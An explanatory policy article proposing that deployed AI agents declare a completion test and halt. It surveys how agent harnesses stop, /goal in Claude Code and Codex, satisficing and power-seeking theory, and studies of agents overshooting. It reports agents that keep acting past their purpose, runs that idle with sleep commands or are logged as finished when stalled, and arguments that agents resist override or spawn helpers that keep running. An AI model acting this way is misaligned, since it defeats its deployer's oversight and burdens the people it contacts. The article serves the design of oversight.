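# Requiring deployed AI agents to declare when they are finished, and to stop

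## How agents decide to stop, and what a rule would add

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, that runs in a loop with software tools and chooses its own next step towards a goal someone has given it. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, search records and chase payments. A legal duty to declare completion would require the deployer, whoever sets the agent running, to state in advance what result counts as done or good enough. The agent would have to halt once it reached that result.

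The worry behind the idea is mundane: an agent may keep running after the person who set it up has moved on. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI and who answers for it, describes an agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running, waking on a schedule or a trigger to read new information and act. According to a 2026 survey cited in the paper, 82% of organisations had come across unapproved agents in their systems, and only a fifth had any procedure for taking old agents out of service. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and the paper treats the figures as rough. Even without them, it is plausible that agents outlast their purpose, because the software stores the instruction but the person who knows why it was written may have changed jobs.

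### The agent loop

A language model by itself receives text, returns text, and then does nothing until the next request. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, turns it into an agent. The harness sends the model the goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns plain text or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "look up this account" or "send this email". The harness carries out any tool call, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back to the model.

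Suppose a firm uses an agent to chase 400 overdue invoices. The model might call a tool that reads the sales ledger on its first pass, draft a reminder to the customer with the oldest debt on its second, and send it on its third. A week later, the harness calls the model again with any replies, and the model offers one customer a payment plan and sends another a firmer letter. Nobody at the firm has to be watching at any point.

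An agent runs only as long as its harness keeps calling the model. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes the cycle as repeating "until someone decides the task is done", which leaves open who or what decides. After each pass, some code determines whether there will be another, and agent products differ in what information that code uses.

### What ends the loop

In the most common and least explicit arrangement, the harness stops when the model's reply contains no tool call. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, treats a reply as final when it is text of the desired type with no tool calls, and Anthropic's equivalent kit works the same way. A model with nothing left to do is expected to write a closing message, but models also write plain text to ask a question or give an update halfway, and the harness has no way to distinguish these from an ending.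 In a trial by Wang and colleagues, 45.5% of the runs under a no-tool-call rule stalled because the model wrote text when it should have acted, which handed control to a user who had nothing to add. They also found that in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, a text reply without a tool call sets the run's status to "finished". The code defines this as having completed the current task, so a run that stops acting partway through is logged as completed, even though a separate status for "stuck" exists.

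Some frameworks use a more explicit signal. In Hugging Face's smolagents framework, the model must call a special tool to submit its final answer, and Google's agent kit has a similar tool for finishing a task. The research framework CAMEL uses a cruder signal, ending the loop when a fixed phrase appears in the model's text. These signals are harder to produce by accident than a missing tool call, but they are still the model's own output, and nothing outside the model has confirmed them.

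A harness can instead test a condition. In Dify, a tool for building AI applications, the builder can write a termination condition that ends a loop when it is true. Such a condition is a completion test if it defines when the task is done and can be checked against evidence. The script, second model or person that applies the test is the evaluator. Somebody has to write a test for each task, a drawback that Wang and colleagues mention and that probably explains why such tests are rare.

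Finally, a hard bound on time, turns or tokens (the small units of text by which providers meter a model's use) ends the run whether or not the task is done. The default is 5 iterations in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, 10 in the home-automation system Home Assistant, 20 steps in Vercel's AI kit and 500 in OpenHands. These defaults exist to contain a run that has gone wrong and are not based on any particular task.

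Wang and colleagues reviewed the documentation of seventeen widely used agent frameworks. In thirteen, the harness decides when to stop by reading a signal that the model generates. By the criteria the survey quotes, six of these stop when the model makes no tool call, three when it calls a finishing tool and two when it produces a fixed phrase. The documentation of the other two doesn't specify the signal. Three more frameworks decide in their own code when to stop, and for one of them, Semantic Kernel, the quoted criterion is the iteration counter. The documentation of the last framework, CrewAI, gives a cap on iterations but no criterion for normal completion. Wang and colleagues chose the seventeen for coverage, not at random, so thirteen out of seventeen is not an estimate of market share. They also read the source code of five other systems inside voice, home-automation and coding products.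 All five checked for tool calls, and three also had a cap.

In most of these systems, then, the only sign that a task is done is the model's own output. The same paper's main finding is that models' reports of their own progress are unreliable at one stage or another of a task.

How far deployers rely on hard bounds is less clear. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 35 developers described how they deal with the risks of agentic products, and only 3 had put in timeouts for agents that overran their expected time or budget. That probably understates the number of bounds in force, since frameworks ship with default caps that developers may not think to mention.

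The length of a run also doesn't show whether work remained. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested on 222 tasks whether agents can work for as long as the user requests. OpenAI's model Astra kept to the time and Anthropic's Fable did not. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs they reviewed, the agent appeared to have finished and then ran an explicit sleep command, which only waits. From outside, such a run looks like one that needed all the requested time.

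### Completion tests in Claude Code and Codex

Two coding agents now let the user supply the completion condition that most frameworks lack. One is Anthropic's Claude Code, which programmers instruct in plain language. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user types /goal followed by a condition of up to 4,000 characters, for instance that every test in a certain folder passes. The condition also serves as the instruction, so work starts at once. The model, Claude, works through a turn, which may contain many tool calls, until it produces a reply that would normally return control to the user. The harness then sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast second model, which returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the harness starts another turn and passes the reason to Claude as guidance. If it is "met", the harness clears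 the goal and records it as achieved. If it is "impossible", meaning the evaluator judges that the condition can never hold, the harness clears the goal and records a failure.

The evaluator receives only the transcript and cannot run commands or open files. It can read the test output if Claude has run the tests, but it has little evidence to go on if Claude has only written that they pass. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose a condition that Claude's output can demonstrate. A good condition includes a measurable end state, a way of proving it, such as a test command that exits without errors, and anything that must not change in the process. Users who want a firmer check can attach a script using a Stop hook.

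Time limits in /goal have the same weakness. A user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, but the clause is then just part of the text that the evaluator reads. Claude reports its progress against the clause, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether it has been met. A hard limit would be a counter in the harness that ends the run regardless of what the two models output. The harness does count turns, tokens and elapsed time and displays them to the user, but it resets these counts when the user resumes an old session.

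The harness also ends the loop if several turns pass without any tool use, and running out of credit clears the goal. The harness skips the check if a background command or a subagent (another agent that Claude has started) is still running at the end of a turn. After 30 minutes of such waiting, it has Claude look at the running tasks and fix or stop any that are stuck.

OpenAI's Codex has a command of the same name. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, noted its arrival on 30 April and described it as OpenAI's version of the "Ralph loop", in which the agent keeps looping until it judges the goal complete or its token budget runs out. The command seems to Willison to rely mostly on two prompts that the harness inserts at the end of a turn. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* calls a Goal a completion contract and lists six parts that the strongest Goals define. The right-hand column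 follows OpenAI's example of an online checkout that responds too slowly.

| Part of a Goal | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What should be true at the end | 95% of checkout requests take less than 120 milliseconds |
| Verification surface | What proves it | The checkout benchmark |
| Constraints | What must not get worse | All correctness tests still pass |
| Boundaries | What the agent may use | The checkout service, the benchmark's files and related tests |
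| Iteration policy | How to choose the next attempt | Note what changed, what the benchmark showed and the best next experiment |
| Blocked stop condition | When to give up and report | The benchmark cannot run, or no valid path remains |

The Goal in OpenAI's example is complete only if the response time falls below 120 milliseconds and no correctness test fails. A drop from 180 to 135 milliseconds is not enough. OpenAI gives "Improve performance" as the weak version of the same request, and advises against using a Goal when the finish line is vague.

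In Codex, unlike in Claude Code, the model that does the work may itself mark the Goal complete. It is instructed to first compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as test results and logs. Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a Goal. According to the guide, running out of budget does not count as completion. Codex should then stop substantive work, summarise what it has done and what stood in the way, and name the next useful step.

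### The same test, turned round

Both products use the completion test mainly to prevent a run from ending before the test has passed. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide for Claude Code users, explains that without a stated condition, Claude may settle for "good enough" and end the loop early. With one, the evaluator "sends it back to work". OpenAI summarizes a Goal as "keep working until this outcome is true", so the user doesn't have to type "keep going" after every turn.

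Under the proposed rule, once the condition held, any further action by the agent for that purpose would be a breach. Until then, the deployer would be free to continue, within whatever hard bound applied, or to give up. In code, the rule and /goal may look almost identical, because /goal also ends its loop on a verdict of "met". But Claude Code then returns control to the user, who can immediately set a stricter goal. The user can also replace the original goal while the work is still under way.

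The two uses also differ in which mistake is more serious. The products guard against an evaluator passing unfinished work, which leaves a programmer with broken code. Failing finished work only wastes some tokens and perhaps leads to a few needless edits. Under the rule, however, failing finished work would be the serious mistake, because every action the agent took afterward would be illegal. Making an evaluator stricter, so that it seldom passes unfinished work, will usually make it slower to pass finished work too, so a deployer could not expect to comply just by switching on /goal.

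Running costs already give deployers a reason to stop their agents in time, and Anthropic's guide recommends clear stopping criteria as a way to save tokens. This incentive is real for a programmer but much weaker for the firm with the invoices, because another reminder costs almost nothing and might bring in several hundred pounds.

### Declare, check, halt, report

The rule has four steps.

1. Declare. Before the run starts, the deployer writes down its purpose, the completion test, the evidence for the test, and a hard bound in case the test never passes.
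2. Check. At stated intervals an evaluator compares the evidence with the test.
3. Halt. Once the test passes or the bound runs out, neither the agent nor anything it started takes further action for that deployment.
4. Report. The deployer records which of the two ended the run, on what evidence, and what was still undone.

The firm with the invoices would declare that its agent is done when customers have paid or signed a payment plan for 95% of the 400 invoices, which is 380, and that it stops after 60 days in any case. A script could count payments and signed plans every night. Suppose the count reaches 380 on day 41. Until then, the agent has acted just as it would have under /goal with the same condition. From that night on, a reminder scheduled for day 43 must not go out, and a subagent negotiating with one slow payer must also stop. The firm's report lists the 20 open invoices. Staff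 may ring those customers the next morning, because the rule applies to the agent and doesn't change what customers owe. If only 350 invoices are settled by day 60, the agent still stops, and the report records that time ran out.

The 95% figure is a satisficing threshold, a level of result that the deployer declares good enough and beyond which the agent seeks no more. It matters here because the last 20 debts are likely to be owed by customers who dispute them or cannot pay. An agent with no threshold would spend all its remaining effort on those customers.

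Some deployments have no end to declare. Anthropic's guide describes routines that start on a schedule or in response to an event, for example to handle incoming bug reports. Each task in a routine exits when it reaches its goal, but the routine runs until someone turns it off. Such a deployment could have a completion test for each bug report, but hardly one for the whole routine.

### Kill switches, step limits and expiry dates

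A kill switch is meant to interrupt an agent that is doing something wrong, either on command or when a triggering event occurs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that someone has to anticipate the triggering events and specify them in advance. This will often be impossible for agents that work on their own in novel situations. A completion test avoids part of the problem, because the deployer has to foresee only what success would look like, and the deployer chose the goal. It also doesn't need anyone standing by to press a button. But it gives no protection before the agent reaches the goal. If the invoice agent starts threatening customers in the second week, with 200 invoices still open, it has not passed its test and the rule would let it continue. Bills that would require kill switches address that problem, so a legislature could sensibly want both.

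Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, made an early argument related to this rule in "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", a 2024 article in *The Atlantic*. He discussed it that October in a podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). In his view, one of the three qualities that make software an agent is that people can set it and forget it. Most services need someone to keep paying or pushing, and every payment is a natural checkpoint. An agent has inertia, as he puts it, and whoever started it "might be long gone". In his example, someone with a grudge pays $500 for a bot to make a person's life miserable wherever that person's name turns up online, then forgets the grudge while the bot carries on.

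Zittrain suggests that an agent should pause after a certain number of steps until a human being revives it. He borrows the idea from the internet, where data travels in packets that pass from router to router. A faulty configuration could send a packet round in circles for ever, so every packet carries a "time to live", a number of hops after which the next router discards it. Some kinds of agent might receive more steps than others, and a label could show the allowance, so that anyone who came across an agent with a million steps might wonder what it was doing. He would also give each agent a sort of licence plate through which others could reach the person or process behind it, and he floats a cap on liability as a reason for deployers to adopt one.

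The proposal in *Who Can Say No?* is closer still. Every agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose in that owner's words, no more permissions than the purpose needs, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. The purpose is at least written down, but the date alone determines when the agent stops.

Both proposals rely on hard bounds, which match the needs of a task only by chance. A step allowance might run out when the invoice agent has settled 150 accounts, or might have thousands of steps left when it has settled 380. If the only limit were an expiry date of day 60, the agent that reached its target on day 41 would keep writing to the last 20 customers for another nineteen days. A completion test would prevent this, but it is much harder to enforce than an expiry date, which needs only a clock. The test needs a ledger that someone keeps up to date and an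 evaluator that reads it correctly.

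## Does a "good enough" threshold make an agent stop?

The invoice agent's 95% target goes back to an idea of Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist. Simon argued in the 1940s and 1950s that people and firms seldom find the best option, because working it out would take more time and information than they have. Instead, they set an aspiration level and take the first option they find that reaches it, which he called satisficing.

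*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025), which puts Simon's ideas into a form a computer can check, writes an aspiration level as a function that gives every result above the level a score of 1 and every other result a score of 0. If the level is 379 settled invoices, 380 and 400 both score 1. A firm that wanted as many settled invoices as possible would instead use the number settled as the score, so 400 would beat 380. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) distinguishes maximisers from satisficers by their behaviour. A maximiser aims for the single best option, and not having reached it yet doesn't affect how it values its choices. A satisficer aims for a range of acceptable results, and its behaviour changes once it is inside that range.

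Simon's searcher stops on reaching the level, but the function above only ranks results. A programmer still has to decide how the agent uses the ranking. The standard rule in AI theory is to choose the action with the highest expected score, and an agent that follows this rule may have no reason to stop at 380.

### Why a finite goal can keep an agent busy

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained the problem in a talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom runs a program that assigns a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and picks the action with the highest expected score. The broom gets no extra points for a second cauldron's worth of water,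 so the goal looks modest.

But the broom can't be certain that the cauldron is full. There may be a slow leak, or "full" may mean slightly above the brim. If the broom is 99.9% sure and has water to spare, another pail still slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full, and therefore the expected score, so the broom keeps pouring. The workshop floods, but the score doesn't fall because Mickey didn't include flooding in it. Soares counts that omission as a separate fault. The limited task becomes open-ended because the broom maximises its expected score.

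The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a similar case in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips keeps counting them because it is never completely sure that it has made a million.

Suppose an agent scores 1 if its task is done and 0 otherwise. It is 99% sure the task is done, and each check lets it find and fix 90% of whatever might still be wrong.

| Check | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gain in expected score |
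|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 99.9% | 0.009 |
| Second | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| Third | 99.99% | 99.999% | 0.00009 |

If checks are free, the agent makes all three and then a fourth, since every gain is positive. If each check costs 0.001, the agent makes only the first and stops at 99.9%. If each costs 0.01, it makes none. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) gives the general rule that an agent should stop once the marginal gain from further planning no longer exceeds its marginal cost. This is the agent's best policy under the paper's assumptions, which include that each further unit of planning costs at least as much as the one before.

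A cost per check therefore solves the problem in principle, but how soon the agent stops depends on how much finishing the task is worth. If finishing is worth £10,000, a cost of 0.001 is £10 per check, and the agent makes one check. If finishing is worth £1 million and each check still costs £10, the agent makes three, because a fourth would gain only £9.

The agent's score also has to include the downside of further work. Reading the ledger again costs the invoice firm a fraction of a penny and bothers nobody. Emailing all 380 customers to confirm that their payments went through also costs the firm almost nothing, but it takes up the customers' time and tries their patience. An agent that weighs only the firm's costs would send the emails.

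### Satisficers that choose to maximise

Another remedy is to give the agent a target it can meet without being certain. In a short blog post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose target is an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure of having made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which meets the target. It then has no reason to make more paperclips or to recount the ones it has.

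His worry is about how the agent gets to 9. It will accept any plan that reaches the target, and one such plan is to turn itself into a maximiser. Writing U for the utility and E for the expected value, he argues that

$$E[U \mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ exists}] \ge E[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}]$$

because a maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Suppose the satisficer has found some complicated strategy that would reach its target. A maximiser could carry out that strategy or a better one. If the agent can rewrite its own code easily, becoming a maximiser may be less work than following the strategy itself, and nothing in the threshold forbids it.

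One reader replied with a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to reach her target. Sally, who wants an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to take 10 instead. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would take the 10, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. An agent that could commit to a whole strategy in advance wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but it would already be acting like a maximiser, which Armstrong took as further support for his argument.

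Other readers were less convinced, because a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. Armstrong conceded this in his reply for an agent whose current conduct will satisfy it for good. The post's title suggests that every satisficer has a drive to maximise, but the argument shows only that being a satisficer doesn't prevent an agent from becoming a maximiser. When several plans are all good enough, the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties, which the threshold doesn't determine. A designer could add a rule that favours the plan with the least effort or the fewest side effects, but the agent's safety would then depend mostly on that rule.

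A reader pointed out that the threshold could cap the *expected number* of paperclips at 9, or cap the *number* at 9 before taking the expectation. Under the first reading, one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips is good enough, because it is worth 10 expected paperclips. Under the second, the same gamble is worth almost nothing, so the agent would prefer a plan that reliably makes 9. The second reading is better, but an agent that maximises a capped number still gains from every recount, like the broom.

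Armstrong tried to fix the design by requiring the agent never to let its expected utility later fall below the target. He concluded that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, because its estimate can't fall without new information. Either would make the agent stop, but a deployer wouldn't want an agent that blinds itself. The invoice agent, for example, would have a reason not to check whether a customer's cheque it had already counted later bounced.

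For a deployer in 2026, the most practical remark in the discussion is that a satisficer might reach its target by building another agent to gather resources, and this helper might continue after the first agent has reached its target. An ordinary language-model agent can't rewrite itself, because it has no access to the model's weights. But many can start subagents or schedule scripts, and a threshold on the parent doesn't automatically apply to these.

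### Counting the reasons to keep going

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a different reason to doubt that satisficing makes an agent willing to stop. Seeking power here roughly means moving to positions from which many outcomes are still reachable. Staying on is the simplest example, because an agent that has shut down can reach no further outcomes.

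They illustrate the argument with the video game *Pac-Man*. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he can end up with either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. A maximiser chooses death in the two where death is worth 10 and survives in the other four, because two of the three outcomes leave Pac-Man alive.

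The paper proves that this requires only a retargetable decision rule, not a maximising one. A rule is retargetable if swapping the values of the outcomes can redirect its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. Most arrangements of values that produce a preference between the two sets then favour the larger set. Even choosing at random has this property, although a rule that always walks into the ghost does not.

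An appendix to the paper extends the result to satisficing agents, and the Pac-Man example shows why it holds. Suppose the agent treats any outcome worth at least 5 as good enough and chooses at random among those. When death is worth 10 or 5, one of the fruits is also good enough, so the agent dies half the time. When death is worth 0, it always survives. It therefore prefers survival in two of the six arrangements and death in none.

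This claim is about most possible goals, not any particular agent. A deployer chooses a purpose rather than drawing one at random, and Turner and Tadepalli describe their step from the theorem to real AI systems as speculation. Still, the result matters for how a designer defines "done". If a score treats "380 settled and halted" and "380 settled and still running" as equally good, there are many more ways to keep running than to halt, so a designer who wants the agent to halt has to include halting in the score.

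*The Veto Variable* (2026) offers a more hopeful view of satisficing. It mainly argues that a goal-directed agent, whatever its goal, will come to treat possible human override as a disadvantage. It allows that a bounded agent, whose drive ends once it meets a threshold, may never do so. That seems right for an agent that has already met its threshold, or that meets it without interference. But an agent that a person might stop at 250 invoices, short of its target, still has a reason to avoid being overridden.

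### Quantilizers and aspiration sets

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which doesn't choose the best action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea as a response to objectives that leave out things people care about. In its example, a maximiser with the task of winning money on the stock market would have no regard for whether it caused a crash.

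A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which is a list of possible actions with a probability for each. The list could be the things a competent credit-control clerk might do, with probabilities based on how often clerks do them. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.1 and 1,000 equally likely actions, it would pick one of the best 100.

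This gives a guarantee about costs that nobody wrote into the score. Write γ(a) for the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding nine-tenths of the distribution can make each remaining action at most ten times as likely, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

$$E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c]$$

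The expected cost is thus at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or ten times when q = 0.1. Suppose one in 10,000 of the clerk's plans leads to a £1 million lawsuit, an expected cost of £100. The quantilizer's expected cost from such plans is at most £1,000, even if all of them rank in the top tenth. If one of these plans has the highest score, a maximiser would choose it every time and incur the full £1 million.

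The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If ordinary clerks' conduct is already harmful, a limit of ten times that harm offers little protection. The bound also applies only to a single draw. An agent that draws afresh at each of three steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely, so the designer should apply the method to whole plans where possible. A quantilizer also has no special tendency to halt. It stops at 380 if stopping is common among the good plans in the base distribution, as it probably is for clerks with other work to do. If the base distribution is made from the logs of agents that never stopped, the quantilizer won't stop either.

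Heitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, come closer to Simon. Instead of a reward to maximise, their agent has several measures of the result and an aspiration set, a bounded range of acceptable totals across all the measures. For the invoice agent, the set might be 375 to 385 settled accounts and no more than five complaints. The agent acts so that the expected totals fall inside the set, and uses performance and safety criteria to choose among the ways of doing so. It never combines the measures into one number, so it can't offset ten more complaints with ten more payments. They consider the single score of a quantilizer too restrictive for many uses.

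An agent of this kind gains nothing from pushing the expected total beyond the acceptable set. But the guarantee covers only the expected total, not each outcome. A plan with an equal chance of settling 360 or 400 accounts has an expected total of 380, although the agent never settles exactly 380. The criteria for choosing among plans would have to rule out such gambles.

The design also assumes a fully observed Markov decision process, a model that lists every state of the world and the probability of moving from each state to the next, and in which the agent always knows its current state. This removes the doubt that kept the broom pouring. If the agent could see for certain that 380 customers had paid, it would gain nothing from another check, even if it were maximising the two-valued score. An agent reading a bank feed with missing and mistaken entries can't be certain, so it could still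 gain from checking again.

### How trained agents treat a bounded goal

The theory describes agents by the formula they follow, but trained systems don't necessarily follow the formula used in their training. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) shows this in a small experiment. Metoyer used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, to train simple neural networks to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Each agent earned a reward for finishing and another for relieving three "needs" that grew over time: to see new places, to pick something up and to open a door.

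The reward for relief at each step equals the fall in a total drive, so the rewards over a whole episode add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The drive starts at 0.75 and can't go below zero, so an agent can earn at most 0.75 from relief. Metoyer gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. The best policy is to use it once or twice and then finish the task. On each of 200 sampled layouts per task, he found a route to the goal that earned more than 0.75.

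The networks didn't learn this. They learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action, and in 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. The failed agents went on choosing their actions almost at random. With a penalty of 0.01 for each reset, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded, but with a penalty of 0.1, every run did. These are tiny networks, not language models, so the rates don't carry over to the invoice agent. The results do show that a cap on what an agent can gain doesn't ensure sensible behaviour below the cap, and that an explicit penalty can help a great deal if it is large enough.

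Language models have shown a different failure. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku to keep a quantity close to a target of 100 while it drifted up and down at random. Each test had ten trials of 100 steps. At every step, the model chose how much to consume and saw the result, with the whole history available. With one quantity, both models largely succeeded and were able to wait when the level was too high.

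When they had to manage two independent quantities, both models repeatedly drove one far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini managed both levels well for about 40 steps, then kept consuming the second and finished 227 above the target. In another, it increased its consumption by 5 at almost every step, reached 325 units in a single step, and finished 10,978 above the target. Another test rewarded the models for balancing two quantities with diminishing returns. Both models tended to put everything into one, and an explicit hint about balance reduced these failures but did not eliminate them.

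Pihlakas and Kuriakose marked the failures by hand and published selected examples, but gave no overall failure rates. Some trials went well from start to finish. Both models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards. They sometimes failed to keep to a clear upper limit for 100 steps, possibly because they fell back on maximising or just copied the pattern of their own recent actions. A realistic completion test often has two parts, such as 380 settled accounts and few complaints.

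In newer work, agents sometimes go past "good enough" in practical tasks. *SimulCost* (2026) tests whether language models can tune physics simulations using little computation. A simulation has converged when a finer calculation no longer changes the answer much, the usual sign that it is accurate enough. Experts who read the logs found runs in which the model reached convergence early but kept looking for the "optimal solution", although it had been told that every attempt added to the computation used. They also found runs in which a model treated convergence as the only sign of success and stopped too soon.

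*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that search for evidence, judge the results useless, and search again. It tested several explanations, mostly on small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One was that the agents thought they weren't allowed to answer without evidence. When given permission, Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but regardless of the evidence. Where a source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. Telling agents the stopping rule, the cost of searching, or a running count of failures wasn't enough. Every model did better when ordinary code outside the model enforced the stopping rule.

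Agents given a target number can also fall short of it. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of distinct items, such as pieces of code with a certain property, and used an external program to count the valid ones. Claude Code and Codex completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only 3 of the 9 tasks with 100 items in each condition. In a more controlled comparison, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 31% of tasks under one ordinary harness and 17% under another. When the harness kept track of which items the agent had submitted, success rose to 69% and 78%. Refusing to let the agent finish early was not enough alone for the larger targets.

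Cai and colleagues count any total at or above the target as success, so their results don't show how often agents overshoot. But together with the search experiments, these results suggest that a model follows a number in its instructions only loosely, sometimes stopping short of it and sometimes overshooting, and that a count kept outside the model guides the run better.

### A threshold in the objective or in the harness

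A deployer can put the 95% target in the agent's objective, meaning whatever its training and instructions lead it to pursue, or in the harness. This choice affects how the agent behaves before it reaches the target. An invoice agent that aims for 380 settled accounts can leave the 20 most difficult customers alone from the first day. An agent that aims for all 400 may spend its first week pressing a customer who disputes the debt, because that customer counts towards its goal. If the harness ends the run at 380, both agents stop at the same point, but the second has done more harm by then.

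An inspector can check the harness much more easily, because its stopping rule is a few lines of ordinary code. The inspector can read the code, then test the harness on a ledger with 379 settled accounts and another with 380. If the harness doesn't call the model again at 380, that loop ends even if the model would have kept working. Subagents and scheduled messages need a separate halt.

An inspector has no comparable test for an objective. The inspector can read the instruction "stop at 380" but can't tell from it what the model will do. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues against the common assumption that a model pursues the objective it was trained on. Training only approximates that objective, which is itself usually a stand-in for what the developer wants. Watching the agent helps somewhat, but the trial in which GPT-4o mini behaved well for only 40 steps would have passed a 30-step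 inspection.

A law that needs evidence of compliance should therefore require the threshold in the harness, but the deployer would do well to put it in the instructions too. *Take Goodhart Seriously* also argues that optimisation favours resistance to controls, because controls rule out some of the highest-scoring courses of action. An agent whose goal is met at 380 payments has less reason to get round the harness than one still pursuing the last 20.

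## Writing a completion test that can be enforced

An inspector can test a threshold in the harness only if the deployer has worded it precisely enough for a programmer to turn it into code. "The agent will improve collections" is too vague, because some readers would consider it satisfied after one extra payment and others only after all 400.

A usable test has six parts: the end state, the evidence that proves it, the evaluator, the constraints that must hold during the run, the deadline, and the consequences of failure. The list resembles the six parts of a Codex Goal, except that a Goal has no deadline among its parts and lets the working agent act as its own evaluator. For the invoice agent, the full clause could read:

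> 1. **End state.** The task is complete when at least 380 of the 400 invoices in Schedule A are settled. An invoice is settled when the full amount has cleared in the firm's bank account or the customer has signed a payment plan. The firm may not add invoices to Schedule A after the start. For each unsettled invoice it cancels, the required number falls by one.
> 2. **Evidence.** The evidence is the bank's daily statement and the signed plans in the firm's document store. The firm keeps a copy of both for every night of the run.
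> 3. **Evaluator.** A script counts the settled invoices at 2 a.m. each night. The agent cannot edit the script or the evidence. If the script fails on two successive nights, the agent pauses until the script works again.
> 4. **Constraints.** The agent sends each customer at most one message a week, and none to a customer who has disputed the debt in writing. After a fifth complaint, it pauses until the credit manager has reviewed its messages.
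> 5. **Deadline.** The run ends 60 days after it starts, even if the task is incomplete. Pauses do not extend the deadline.
> 6. **Halt and failure.** Once a nightly count shows that the task is complete, or the deadline arrives, neither the agent nor anything it started may contact a customer, change a record or start another process. The firm cancels all scheduled messages. A payment that later bounces does not restart the agent. Within two working days, the firm records the final count, what ended the run and which invoices remain open. If the deadline ended the run, the credit manager takes over the open invoices, and any further run needs a new declaration.

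Much of the clause defines words that seem obvious. "Paid" could mean that the customer claims to have paid, that the bank has received a transfer, or that the money has cleared. The clause also makes the halt depend on the nightly count, not on the payments themselves. If the 380th customer pays at 3 p.m. and the agent sends someone else a reminder at 4 p.m., it has broken no rule, because the script hasn't run the count yet. The firm may send a few needless reminders, but nobody has to argue about what information the agent should have had at 4 p.m.

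### What an inspector could do with each version

| Inspector's task | "Improve collections" | Full clause |
|---|---|---|
| Find the day the agent should have stopped | There is no such day | Rerun the script on the saved evidence and take the first night with 380 |
| Find actions that broke the rule | Argue about what counts as an improvement | List every message after that night |
| Judge the agent's conduct before the end | No standard to apply | Count messages per customer and complaints |
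| Judge a run that never succeeded | Nothing to check | Look for action after day 60 and for the firm's record |

If the saved evidence gives 377 on day 40 and 380 on day 41, a reminder in the mail server's log for day 43 is a breach. The inspector doesn't need to understand the model or ask why it sent the message.

This works because the script always gives the same answer for the same evidence. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) require the same consistency of every rule that governs an agent. Each rule is a function that takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed action and any relevant facts about other agents, and returns the probability that the action would break the rule. An auditor with the same inputs can reproduce each decision. A language model that reads the transcript and decides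 whether collections have "improved" may give different verdicts on the same evidence.

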